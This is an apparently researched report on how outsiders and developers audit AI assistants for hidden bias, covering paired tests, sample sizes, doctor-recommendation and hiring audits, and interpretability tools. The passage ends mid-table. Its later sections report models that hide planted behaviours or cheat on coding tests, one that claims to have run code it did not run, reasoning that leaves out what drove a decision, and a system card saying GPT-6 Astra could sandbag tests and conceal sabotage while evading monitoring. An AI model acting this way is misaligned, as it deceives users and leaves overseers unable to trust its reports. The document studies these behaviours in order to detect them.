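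6. Ask again as someone else. As a test for bias, one swap is close to worthless, because answers vary so much by chance that a proper test needs many repetitions. The swap is more useful as a source of ideas. If the "male" answer mentions stock options and a higher figure, the user can look into both, whether or not the difference was due to chance. Asking the assistant to explain the difference adds little, because its explanation may not reflect what produced the answer.

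7. Pool results with other people. This is the only step on the list that can give users good evidence of a disparity, and it does little for someone who needs an answer today. Everyone has to send the same question, record the full answer and report it even when it looks unremarkable. Screenshots on social media don't meet that standard, because people mostly post the shocking ones. The group should also decide in advance what to compare, such as the dollar figure or the cost of the recommended product, so that a difference counts even if it seems natural to the people looking at it. Pooling can expose covert persuasion too. As Velez and colleagues point out, a chatbot can persuade people only through what it writes, so outsiders who keep sending it the same prompts can detect when its answers change.

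## How does an outside auditor measure a hidden disparity?

A paired test becomes an audit when its design rules out chance and quirks of the test as explanations for a gap. This takes hundreds or thousands of answers, but they are cheap to collect. Young and Matthews paid commercial providers about $15 for some 37,000 answers about pain. It is harder to find out whether a result also holds for the product people use and for users the auditor did not consider.

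### Choosing a request and an outcome

An auditor who suspects that an assistant suggests lower salaries to women needs a request that people really make. Harvey and colleagues consider requests collected from actual users best. Examples the company publishes are next best, because a tool should at least handle the uses its maker recommends.

The auditor also needs an outcome she can score. Abeliuk and colleagues sort outcomes into five groups: how rich the wording is, how firm or hesitant the advice sounds, which points it covers, whether the stated facts change, and any number it recommends. A number is the easiest to compare. What counts as good service depends on the tool. Harvey and colleagues point out that refusing to answer a direct question is bad service from a shopping assistant but may be good service from a tutor meant to let students find the answer themselves.

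Auditors often limit the model to simple answers. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) told models to reply with only a dollar figure or only "Yes" or "No." Millions of such answers are easy to score, but they hide differences in tone and detail, and few people talk to an assistant this way. Born and colleagues addressed this by letting the model answer freely in their first experiment and using those answers to compile the list of 25 terms for the second.

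### Varying the identity cue

The auditor then writes versions of the request that differ only in the identity cue. This is easy to get wrong. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five recent models 40,726 requests to judge job applicants, borrowers and patients who differed only in name. In one side test, rewording the instructions seemed to shift the models' judgments against Black applicants by 0.32 points. But the Black names happened to be on weaker applications. When the researchers compared the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01 points.

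An auditor needs several names for each group. If every woman in the test is called Emily, the auditor can't tell whether the AI is responding to gender or to that particular name. Vohra and Ravikiran used five names for each combination of race and gender, and Young and Matthews used ten for most of their cases.

Even a long list of names tests only one kind of cue. Tonneau and colleagues signaled the user's race through a name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit label such as "User is a Black male." They sent 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice, written so that the right answer did not depend on race or gender. Different lists of names shifted the answers in almost the same way, with a correlation of about 0.99. The shifts from dialect had a correlation of only about 0.49 with those from the other cues.

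The choice of cue could even reverse the direction of the measured disparity. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, Black users appeared to get more favorable answers than white users with some cues and less favorable answers with others. Overall, the type of cue affected the answers more than the race it signaled. An audit that uses only names therefore supports a conclusion about how a tool responds to names, and auditors would need to test more cues to extend that conclusion to everyone in the group.

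### How many answers are enough?

An AI can give different answers to the same request, so the auditor first repeats the request unchanged to measure how much the answers vary. Young and Matthews call this variation the noise floor. They cite research by Bellibatlu and colleagues on six models acting as medical assistants. When the researchers compared pairs of responses to an identical request, the decisions differed in 2.5% to 23.7% of pairs, depending on the model. If changing the patient's gender alters 10% of decisions and repeating the request unchanged also alters 10%, the auditor has no evidence that gender affects the decisions. Some tools' answers barely vary. Harvey and colleagues consistently got the same answer when they repeated a question to Amazon's Rufus, so they asked each question only once.

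The amount of random variation determines how many answers the auditor needs. By convention, she accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no gap, and wants 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a gap that exists. Let d be the gap in standard deviations and n the number of answers per group. The difference between the two averages then has a random error of √(2/n) standard deviations. To satisfy both conditions, the gap must be 2.80 times that error (1.96 for the false-alarm limit plus 0.84 for the power):

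d = 2.80 × √(2/n), so n = 2 × 2.80² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

If the answers follow bell curves, the probability that a single swapped pair favors the man is Φ(d/√2). The function Φ converts a distance from the middle of the bell curve into a probability. The table gives the results of both formulas for the smallest and largest gaps between models in the negotiation study, and for one in between.

| Gap (d) | One pair favors the man | Answers needed per group |
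|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 54% | 800 |
| 0.28 | 58% | 200 |
| 0.56 | 65% | 50 |

To detect a gap half as large, an auditor needs four times as many answers. Born and colleagues collected about 10,000 answers per gender from each model, enough to detect gaps as small as 0.04. With 30 answers per group for their salary question, Sorokovikova and colleagues could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.72 or more.

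Percentages need a slightly different formula. To tell CrowdStrike's baseline of 19% flawed code from the 27.2% it reported for Tibet, an auditor needs about 410 answers per group:

n = 2.80² × (0.19 × 0.81 + 0.272 × 0.728) / (0.272 − 0.19)² ≈ 410

CrowdStrike had 250 per configuration, enough to count on detecting a rise to about 30%.

The auditor needs fewer answers if she compares different patients within the same case. Young and Matthews did this, and where possible also used the same seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices. Differences between cases then cancel out. If half of the variation in the answers comes from the case, comparing within cases halves the number of answers needed.

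But more repetitions can't replace more cases. Young and Matthews' first study had only six. In a test that treats each case as one observation, chance alone would make all six point in the same direction 2 times in 64, or 3.1% of the time. To survive a correction for seven comparisons, that probability has to be below about 0.7%, so no finding from those six cases could have passed, however many answers the study collected.

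### Planning the comparisons in advance

An auditor who checks enough outcomes will find a gap somewhere. If she runs 20 independent tests at the 5% significance level on a tool that treats everyone the same, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each one has to meet a threshold of 0.25%. This keeps the overall risk of a false alarm below 5%, but detecting a gap of 0.14 now takes about 1,520 answers per group instead of 800. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is more lenient and limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings an auditor reports.

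Vohra and Ravikiran applied the lenient version of the correction to 36 planned comparisons. In hiring, the models rated applications with Black names 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale than those with white names. Taken alone, this difference would just have passed the usual threshold, but it did not pass after the correction. They report it as too uncertain to count, but do not claim that it is zero.

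Such a correction works only if the auditor counts every comparison she might have reported, so she writes down her hypotheses, outcomes and rules for excluding answers before she collects data. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favored minority applicants when rating them one at a time but put some of them at a disadvantage when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran decided in advance that their main question would be whether this reversal also occurred for Black applicants in hiring, and they found that it did not.

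Young and Matthews did not preregister their plans. They acknowledge that they finalized their hypotheses after seeing the results of the first study, and they call the analysis exploratory. This weakens a null result less than it would weaken a finding of bias, because trying many analyses tends to find gaps rather than hide them.

### What a null result can rule out

A result of "no significant difference" may only mean that the test was too small, so a good audit report includes the smallest gap the test could have found. Vohra and Ravikiran also checked their method by planting known gaps in the data. When they planted a gap of 0.50 in the triage rankings, their analysis recovered 0.48. When they planted 0.10, it recovered 0.08, but that estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

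They then asked whether their data ruled out a ranking penalty as large as the biggest one in the charity study, 0.067 places. The hiring data did, because any penalty was at most 0.052 places. They could not rule out penalties of up to 0.132 places for lending and 0.232 for triage. The finding of "no significant difference" is therefore reassuring for hiring but leaves the question open for lending and triage.

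The format of a test can also reveal its purpose to the model. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed a model one application under four names side by side, it always ranked all four equally. In answer to an open question about the request's purpose, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They also gave tied ranks to applications that differed only in a hobby or neighborhood, so the ties were not specific to race. When the researchers disguised the comparison by mixing applications of different quality, only 2% of the answers mentioned a fairness test. An auditor can avoid the side-by-side comparison by sending each version in a separate conversation, though an unnatural request could still look like a test.

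### An audit of doctor recommendations

In *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (August 2026), Gillani and Baig applied many of these methods to doctor recommendations, which patients now ask assistants for. In each of their 3,024 main requests, they described a patient and five invented family doctors, and asked the model to recommend one doctor and give a short reason. The patient was new in town, managing a chronic condition, or uninsured and paying out of pocket.

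A random draw determined each doctor's name, place in the list, rating, fee, reviews, experience and other features. Among real doctors, these features are correlated. The best-rated doctors may also be the most expensive, so an auditor can't easily tell which feature a model responded to. When every feature varies independently, the auditor can estimate a feature's own effect from the difference in how often models choose doctors with and without that feature.

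The researchers finalized the requests and the analysis before the main data collection. They then gathered 40,068 usable answers from six small open-weight models and GPT-4o mini. The models chose among five doctors, so each doctor had a 20% chance of being chosen on average. The table shows how many percentage points each change added to or subtracted from that chance.

| Change in the doctor's profile | Effect on the chance of being recommended |
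|---|---|
| Rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 | +31.4 |
| Fee of $190 instead of $90 | −20.0 |
| 400 reviews instead of 12 | +8.4 |
| Fifth in the list instead of first | −6.2 |
| Latest review 3 days old instead of 11 months | +3.8 |
| South Asian name instead of white | +2.9 |
| Hispanic name instead of white | +2.8 |
| Woman's name instead of man's | +2.5 |
| Black name instead of white | +1.3 |
| East Asian name instead of white | +0.3 (may be chance) |

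Affiliation with a university hospital made no reliable difference. The effects of gender and ethnicity were roughly additive, so Hispanic women had a 5.7-point advantage over white men.

Gillani and Baig converted the effects into fees to make them easier to picture. A doctor lost 20 points when the fee rose by $100, or 0.2 points per dollar, so a woman's name was worth about $12.50 a visit. First place in the list was worth about $11 compared with the average of the other places. These conversions are rough because a doctor lost 14.5 points over the first $50 of the increase and only 5.6 over the second. A woman's name is worth about $9 at the first rate and $23 at the second.

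The tilts run opposite to those that studies of human discrimination usually find. Gillani and Baig suggest that developers' training against bias has overcorrected, but their data can't confirm this. The patient probably loses little, since a clearly better rating outweighs the effect of any name. The effect on doctors is larger, because a small tilt repeated over many recommendations moves patients from one practice to another.

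When the researchers compared names within the same gender and ethnic group, some did clearly better than others. This should not happen if the models were responding only to gender and ethnicity, so part of the measured disparity may come from the particular names in the test. The preference for women also varied by model, from almost nothing in one to a clear effect in others.

Most patients don't use small open-weight models, so Gillani and Baig also ran a pilot with four newer Claude models, including Fable 5. The models again chose doctors with women's names more often. Unlike in the main test, they also favored East Asian names, choosing them 31–36% of the time, compared with 12–19% for white names and 9–13% for Black names. But each model answered only 50 requests, and the researchers collected the answers inside a coding tool instead of under the audit's standard conditions. The pilot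 therefore justifies little beyond running the full test on these models.

### Why a model's explanation is weak evidence

The seven models gave sensible-sounding explanations for their recommendations. Depending on the model, 57–91% of the explanations mentioned the doctor's rating and 42–56% mentioned the price. At most 0.03% mentioned gender, at most 0.03% mentioned ethnicity, and at most 4% mentioned position in the list. Reading all of the more than 21,000 explanations that the researchers coded would not have revealed the effect of names.

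A model produces an explanation the same way it produces any other text, by predicting likely words. "She has the highest rating" is a likely justification for choosing a doctor, regardless of what determined the choice. In the main test, the models named the doctor before giving a reason, so the written reason could not have influenced the choice. Asking for the reason first made little difference to the main effects.

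A model may leave names out of its explanations without being deceptive. When a female doctor has the best rating and a low fee, those are good reasons to recommend her, and the model might have chosen her under a man's name too. A tilt of 2.5 points matters only in close calls, and you can't tell from a single answer whether it was one of them. Even honest explanations of every recommendation could therefore fail to reveal the overall pattern.

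*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models pairs of job, loan and university applications that differed in one respect, and examined the models' step-by-step reasoning in cases where the decision changed. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion. Where the two versions led to different decisions, it cited religion as a reason in only 12.4% of responses. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a serious obstacle for one applicant and as acceptable for the other.

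Some of those decisions probably changed at random, because the researchers ran each version only once. In those cases, religion had no influence for the reasoning to report, so the 12.4% may understate how complete the reasoning was. But chance can't plausibly explain the overall gap in approvals across 2,500 applications, and the reasoning seldom revealed it.

Models sometimes reveal what influenced them. When Arcuschin and colleagues reported no hidden bias for a combination of model and factor, it was usually because the model openly cited the factor. If an assistant writes that it suggested a lower salary because the user is a woman, the auditor has a valuable lead, but if it cites only the job market, the auditor still has to run the paired test.

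### From the programmers' interface to the product

Most auditors send their requests through an API, the interface that lets programs use a model directly. This is fast and cheap, but it bypasses the finished product that ordinary users talk to, which has its own system prompt, filters and memory.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, asked seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same questions through the API and in the chat products. In the chat products, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points lower on average, and repeated answers agreed less often. Rankings could also change. On a test of social bias, GPT-5.4 Thinking did better than GPT-5.3 Instant through the API but worse in the chat product. When the researchers added publicly circulated versions of the products' system prompts to the API requests, the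 API answers became about as inconsistent as the chat answers, but the accuracy gap barely changed. The researchers could not verify that the API and chat products used exactly the same models.

An auditor can't simply correct for the difference between the API and the chat product, because its direction varies. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) held long conversations in which a simulated user voiced delusional or conspiratorial ideas. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior, such as reinforcing the delusion, through the API as in the chat product. GPT-5 did somewhat worse in the chat product. Neither study compared how different users fare, so they don't show whether a salary gap measured through the API would be larger or smaller in ChatGPT.

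The most direct approach is to test the product itself, as Harvey and colleagues did with Amazon's app. Wang, Baumann and colleagues have released a program that automates such tests on chat sites. They sent no more than 150 requests every three hours to avoid burdening the companies. At that rate, collecting the 1,600 answers needed to detect a gap of 0.14 would take 32 hours, and collecting the 20,000 that Born and colleagues got from each model would take almost 17 days. The companies' terms of service may also forbid automated use.

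An auditor can also test a copy of the product built from the same model and system prompt. Harvey and colleagues describe obtaining what looked like the system prompt of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's tutoring chatbot, by asking for it. But a copy would lack Khanmigo's calculator, so testing its arithmetic would not show how well Khanmigo does arithmetic. Harvey and colleagues recommend checking any copy against a few answers from the real product.

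Products also change between tests, often without a new name. When Kirgis and colleagues retested the same API model after two months, its behavior had completely reversed. An audit is therefore evidence about one version at one time, and Born and colleagues say this of their own results. Gillani and Baig propose auditing models regularly. They have frozen their requests and analysis so that anyone can run the same test on a new model with one command.

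### Invented users and real ones

Audits typically define a user by a name, an age and a job, but real people also vary from one context to another. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) profiled the psychology of 1,667 Reddit users in several contexts each. It found that 74% of the variation was within the same person across contexts, and only 26% was between people. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) reports that a language model playing a fixed character behaves almost the same in every situation. Audits that rely on such characters could therefore miss a bias that appears only when, for example, a user is frightened or in a hurry.

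Real accounts also contain a history. For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) paid 800 users of ChatGPT and Gemini to paste prepared questions into their own accounts. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla in 93% of answers through the API but in only 35% of answers to real users. The models are old, but a difference this large shows how much an anonymous test can miss. Simulated users with a written profile produced about as much variety in answers as real users, and often more. They are a promising substitute, provided the answers vary for the same reasons.

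An auditor who uses real accounts can't control how they differ. Men's and women's accounts differ in occupations, interests and past questions, so a gap between the answers they receive might reflect something relevant to the request. Recruiting participants is also slow. *Biased or Personalized?* (2026) describes a software development study that used people's own ChatGPT memories, but six of its 20 participants had no saved memories.

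Donated conversations provide more material. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) collected 138,231 conversations from 300 people, who received $5 for the conversations and small extra payments for a survey and other files. But donors decide what to share, and much of it may be unusable. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), an audit of companion chatbots, started with 553 donated transcripts and kept 145 after removing very short ones and role-play unconnected to the user's real identity.

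A promising compromise is to replay each real history twice, changing only the name, the pronouns and other signs of gender. This would keep the realistic detail and restore the controlled comparison. Tonneau and colleagues came close when they placed people's earlier conversations with a model before the test question, but they compared the histories of different people. Wang, Ho and Koyejo want companies to give researchers anonymized or synthetic profiles that resemble those of real users. Such profiles would make these tests possible on a larger scale.

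### Biased judges and untested triggers

When auditors measure the quality of answers, they often use a judge model to score them. A judge that is equally harsh on everyone does little harm because the harshness cancels out when the auditor compares two groups, but one that reacts to the user's identity can create a gap or hide one. Harry and colleagues found that some reward models, which score answers during a model's training, favored the same users that others penalized.

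The auditor can reduce this risk by removing names and pronouns before the judge sees an answer, using a second judge from another developer, and having people score a sample. But human scores are also imperfect. In the conversations about delusions, two human graders' scores correlated at only 0.41, and each grader agreed more closely with the judge model than with the other grader. This is another reason to measure outcomes that need no judgment, such as a dollar figure.

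An outside auditor cannot test every cue, so she may try names, dialects and religions and still miss the one that changes the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues automated part of the search. A language model reads 30 sample applications, suggests features that might affect the decision, and writes pairs of applications with and without each feature. A program then tests the suggestions on larger and larger samples, drops the unpromising ones early, and corrects for the number of suggestions. The search found known biases, such as those involving gender and race, and others that earlier manual analyses had not covered, such as those involving Spanish fluency and formal writing.

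A language model can suggest only what seems plausible from the samples, so the method is of little use for finding an arbitrary planted trigger. Testing every possible trigger quickly becomes too expensive. Suppose the trigger is one of 50,000 words and its effect is as small as the one CrowdStrike reported. At 410 answers per word, the auditor needs about 20 million answers, which would cost roughly $8,000 at the average price Young and Matthews paid. If the trigger is a combination of two words, the cost rises to about $200 million, before any correction for the number of tests.

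## What can auditors with inside access find?

A developer can read real conversations, run its model in ways that customers can't, examine the model's internal computations and search its training text. Each kind of access can help an auditor find things that ordinary questioning misses, but nobody has shown that any of them reliably reveals hidden biases.

### Real conversations

OpenAI has the requests that people send to ChatGPT, and in 2024 it used them to test whether the assistant answers people differently depending on their names. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, contains the full study, and OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) summarizes it. The models tested are long out of date, but the method is still of interest.

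In the study's paired test, ChatGPT answered the same request for users with different names, such as John and Amanda. A judge model, GPT-4o, compared the two replies without being shown which name had produced which, and rated whether the difference reflected a harmful stereotype. Using a model as the judge also protected users' privacy, because it processed the private conversations and gave the researchers only the overall patterns. The study covered two genders, four racial and ethnic groups, 66 tasks and six models.

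To check the judge, the researchers had human raters assess the same public conversations. The judge and the raters agreed more than 90% of the time on gender stereotypes, but agreement was lower on race and ethnicity. On the paper's measure, where 1 is perfect agreement, the judge scored 0.86 for gender but only 0.34 for stereotypes about Hispanic users. The judge also found fewer racial stereotypes than gender stereotypes, but it may have missed some that people would have noticed, so this is weak evidence that racial stereotypes were rarer.

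OpenAI found no difference between the groups in overall quality, such as accuracy. The judge found harmful stereotypes in about 0.1% of cases overall, and up to about 1% in some subject areas with older models. They were more common in open-ended tasks with long answers, and most common in requests to write a story. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest rate of the six models. Some differences were not clearly harmful. For example, users with female-sounding names more often got stories with female heroes.

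A rate of 0.1% is compatible with the salary gaps that Born and colleagues found. The rate covers all sorts of requests, many of which have little to do with gender, so a large bias in salary advice would barely affect it. The judge also evaluated one pair of replies at a time, so it could not detect a gap that appears only in the average of many pairs.

Inside access also let the researchers compare models before and after the later stages of training. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* reports that these stages, which include reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for answers that score well), significantly reduced harmful stereotypes. This counts against the theory that training on ratings is a major source of bias, at least for the stereotypes this judge could recognize.

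The study compared replies to requests that differed only in the user's name, so it could not detect biases that depend on something else, such as other facts in the assistant's memory. It would also miss a bias that develops over a long conversation. It focused on English, common American names and two genders, and many people never tell ChatGPT their name.

OpenAI made the method part of its standard tests. Its system cards (safety reports) for GPT-5.5, from April 2026, and GPT-5.6, from July, each still have a section on first-person fairness.

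### Searching without a suspect

The name study tested a specific suspicion, but an auditor may not know what to look for. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how often an auditor finds a planted behavior without being told what it is. They built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, with four versions for each of 14 behaviors. The behaviors included constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The models rarely admitted to their behavior.

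The auditor was an agent running on the language model Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model under test and set that model's system prompt, and it usually had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and another model judged whether any of them was right. The agent made 16 attempts on each of the 56 models with each tool, or 896 attempts per tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
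| None (ordinary chat) | 35.5% |
| Has the model continue a raw text, with a helper model writing many openings | 58.0% |
| Has the model write the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Dictates the first words of the model's answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Provides records of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Adjusts the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

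The three best tools don't look inside the model, but they require control over the exact text it receives, which users of a chat product normally lack. Without the helper model, the same three tools did no better than ordinary chat. One reason is that the agent often didn't use its tools. In two-thirds of the attempts in which it could have the model continue a raw text, it never did.

Through ordinary chat, the agent reliably uncovered self-promotion, flattery and attempts to form an emotional bond, because these appear in answers to many kinds of questions. Other behaviors appear only if the auditor happens to raise the right subject or claims to be the right kind of user. One version of a model that was skeptical of AI regulation showed its skepticism only when discussing specific laws, and the agent identified it through ordinary chat in 1 of 16 attempts.

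But a behavior can depend on context and still be easy to find. One group of models withheld information when a user might harm animals, and the agent uncovered this through ordinary chat in 60 of 64 attempts. Perhaps it often asked about animals when it tested the models' values. The difficulty of finding such a behavior depends on how likely an auditor is to come across the right context.

Of the 14 behaviors, the favoritism toward Anthropic researchers most resembles a disparity between users, because it depends on who the user claims to be. Ordinary chat rarely uncovered it. But when the agent had the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic, so the agent compared how the model treated people from different AI companies. It identified the favoritism in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

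In this case, the auditor got the missing identity cue from the model. This could make the search for a trigger much cheaper. Testing 50,000 possible trigger words would cost about $8,000 at the prices in the previous section, but testing ten good guesses would cost less than $2. A list with one correct guess is useful even if the auditor can't tell which guess is correct. In a real audit, though, the list may contain no correct guess, or there may be nothing to find.

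Tools that read or change the models' internal activity gave mixed results. Among models trained on documents describing their behavior, the five tools raised the average success rate on the easiest ones to audit from 40.2% to 46.9%. One tool, a sparse autoencoder, breaks internal activity down into recognizable concepts. It drew the agent's attention to AI regulation and raised the success rate on the skeptical model from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16. On some harder models, these tools did slightly worse than ordinary chat.

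The agent can also fail to use good evidence from a tool. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder pointed to concepts from programming competitions, but the agent asked only general questions about puzzles and code. The tool meant to make models more honest often made them report faults they didn't have, which led the agent to follow false leads.

The 58.0% success rate comes mainly from models that learned their behavior from documents describing it. The best tool exceeded 80% on these models. On the hardest models, which learned from example conversations, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

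Sheshadri and colleagues say they don't know which kind of test model best represents future systems. They also warn that a behavior added through narrow training may be easier to find than one that emerges more gradually, as an unintended bias probably would. But a more capable agent than Claude Haiku 4.5 might use the tools better.

### Testing a suspicion with a little training

An auditor may suspect a certain behavior but not know when it appears. In November 2026, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, proposed a test for this situation. A model that already has a habit in some contexts should need less training to show it everywhere. The test has four steps:

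1. Collect a few hundred blatant examples of the suspected behavior.
2. Train the model briefly on them, but let only a small, random share of its adjustable numbers change.
3. Repeat the training without this limit.
4. Do the same with a comparison model, or with a behavior the model is not thought to have.

The auditor then calculates how much of the behavior the limited training produced:

R = score after limited training / score after unlimited training

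If R is close to 1 for the suspected behavior and close to 0 for the comparison, the model probably had the habit already. The limit on training matters because without it almost any model learns the behavior, and the difference disappears.

Kane and colleagues first tried limited training on five small models that misbehaved only when told in the system prompt that nobody would review their answers. One, for example, failed to mention obvious dangers under that condition. Ten existing techniques for drawing out hidden behavior could not distinguish these models from well-behaved counterparts, but limited training distinguished all five. It also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the model they were built on. The researchers had chosen these seven partly because their behavior was clear, so a random selection might have given a worse result.

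The method also detected habits that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B sometimes claims to have run code it has not run. When only 5% of the adjustable numbers could change, R was 0.64 for this behavior. It was 0.00 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviors that an earlier large search had failed to provoke. Another model, Gemma 3 27B, tends to express distress after several exchanges. Training it to do this everywhere took less training freedom than training it to answer in Greek or to keep mentioning birds.

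The method does not reveal what triggers a behavior. For the AuditBench model that favored Anthropic researchers, the training examples showed undeserved approval in general, so the result could suggest that the model was prone to such approval, but not which users received it. An auditor looking for unequal treatment would still need paired tests to identify those users.

Kane and colleagues don't claim that the method is reliable enough for real audits. They have not measured how often it misses a behavior or raises a false alarm, or compared it with other methods under realistic conditions. The method also requires being able to train the model, although a developer could offer training as a service without handing over the model.

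### Race and gender inside the model

At each layer, a model represents every word or piece of a word in a text as a long list of numbers, called activations. If the activations change consistently with a person's apparent gender, researchers can try to remove that signal and see whether a gender gap in the model's decisions closes. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) did this for hiring decisions.

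They first had models read invented scenarios about people of different races and genders. They averaged the activations for each group and calculated the difference between the averages for men and women, and between those for Black and white people. Each difference gives a direction, meaning a particular combination of numbers that tends to rise or fall with the person's gender or race. The models then read real résumés with names that signaled race and gender, while the researchers moved the activations to a neutral point along each direction:

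v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the original list of numbers and u is the direction, scaled to length 1. The product v·u measures how far v extends along u, and b is the midpoint between the two groups along u. When only one direction is edited, the new list v′ has the value b along u whether the applicant is called Emily or Thomas. The edit changes nothing in directions perpendicular to u.

These four open-weight models had seemed almost unbiased in a simpler test. With instructions not to discriminate, their interview rates for Black and white applicants differed by less than 2 percentage points. Adding realistic details about the employer, such as its name, location and culture, produced much larger gaps. Mistral Small 24B's gap rose from about 2 points to 11. Across the whole study, which also covered commercial models, gaps reached 12 points and consistently favored Black applicants over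 white ones and women over men.

After the researchers neutralized the race and gender directions, the gaps in the open-weight models were always below 2.5 points and usually below 1. This is good evidence that the models had been using information related to race and gender. It is especially convincing because the directions came from invented scenarios but also worked on real résumés, even when the only clue to race was membership in a historically Black college's alumni network.

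The test is less conclusive about what a direction represents. The direction may include other traits that the model associates with race or gender, so removing it could remove those too. If a gap remained after the edit, the model might still be using gender in a form that the direction did not capture.

The edit can also serve as a remedy, but it lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by 0.1 to 0.5 points for two of the models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the other two. In a medical assistant, removing information about a patient's sex could make some answers worse, because sex is sometimes relevant to treatment.

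These were decisions about applicants, and they favored a different group than the salary advice did. In one scenario, Claude 4 Sonnet's interview rate was 10–11% higher for women than for men. A later version, Claude Sonnet 4.6, suggested lower salaries to women in the experiment by Born and colleagues. An auditor who had tested only hiring decisions might have expected the opposite. Nobody appears to have tried the same edit on salary advice. If removing the gender direction closed the salary gap, it would show that the lower figures depend on the model's internal representation of the user's gender.

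Some researchers at AI companies have become more practical about what they expect from studying models' internals. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind explains why his team now focuses on tasks where it can measure whether its methods help with safety problems in today's models.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. A developer can read all of it, while users often see only a summary. But the full text can still leave out what changed a decision, as with the loan applications in the previous section. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed when the applicant's apparent race or gender changed, and its written reasoning never cited either as a factor.

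The automated search for such omissions by Arcuschin and colleagues can find many of them without access to a model's internals. To test the method, the researchers instructed Gemma 3 27B to favor or disfavor certain applicants. In half of the 80 cases, they also told it to keep the bias out of its reasoning. The search found 34 of these 40 secret biases and correctly identified the direction of each one it found. It missed the other six because the model that checked the reasoning wrongly classified ordinary financial terms as an admission of bias.

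Models differ widely in how openly they discuss race and gender. Grok 4.1 Fast cited one race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary answers, while GPT-4.1 cited it in 6%. But mentioning such a factor doesn't prove that a model is biased. In loan decisions, for example, Grok sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant.

Training in step-by-step reasoning did not make the explanations more complete. On loan applications, QwQ-32B, which had this training, had the same number of unmentioned biases as a related model without it, though not all of them were the same.

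Models' written reasoning may be getting less informative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra has more control than GPT-5.6 Sol over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and it sometimes concealed sabotage.

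These tests were not about bias, and OpenAI says Astra is otherwise better behaved than its predecessor. But the company concludes from the tests that developers need auditing methods that go beyond reading a model's reasoning.

### Searching the training data

A developer can also search the training text for the source of a bias. If a model keeps recommending one brand, an auditor could look for unusually similar passages praising it. An outsider can't do this unless the developer publishes the data.

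Developers publish little about such checks. The training data section of Astra's system card mentions filtering, including to reduce personal information, but does not say whether OpenAI looked for planted preferences or stereotypes. General quality filters are not enough. Graf and colleagues found that pages with planted comments passed these filters about as often as pages with ordinary comments.

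An auditor who has a model from before and after additional training can compare the two versions to learn what the training was about. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues in which an AI agent compared the two versions' activations. The agent identified the subject of the training significantly more accurately than agents that could only question the model. This method could help an operator check a model that a supplier has modified, but it may be less useful for finding a preference that the model picked up from the trillions of words in its original training.

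Searching the training data is also better for finding tampering than unintended bias. A campaign to plant biased text may leave similar phrases or a cluster of related websites, but a model can learn to suggest lower salaries to women from accurate salary surveys. Removing those surveys would remove facts that a user may need to negotiate better pay.

Suspicious passages that an auditor finds in the training text may have had no effect on the model. To find out, a developer could train two small models that differ only in whether their training text includes those passages, then run the same paired test on both. An effect in the small models would be only a clue about a large one, as with the brand preferences that Graf and colleagues planted.

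## Who must look for these failures, and who is allowed to?

Laws that require companies to test for bias mainly cover decisions about people, such as whom to hire. Laws against deception and manipulation also cover advice, but they fit advice that someone paid to influence much better than unintended bias. Outside researchers can run paired tests, although companies' terms restrict some of them. The evaluators who began working inside Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026 have far better access, but their published assignments concern other risks.

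An assistant might advise a woman to ask for a lower salary than it would suggest to a man with the same experience, without anyone having intended this. Or a job site paid by employers might use the system prompt to instruct its assistant to keep salary requests low. The table shows how far three laws cover these two cases.

| Rule | Advice to the candidate | An employer's decision about her | Who can get the evidence |
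|---|---|---|---|
| Section 5 of the US FTC Act | Covered if it is deceptive or unfair | Mostly a matter for employment law | The FTC, which can demand company records |
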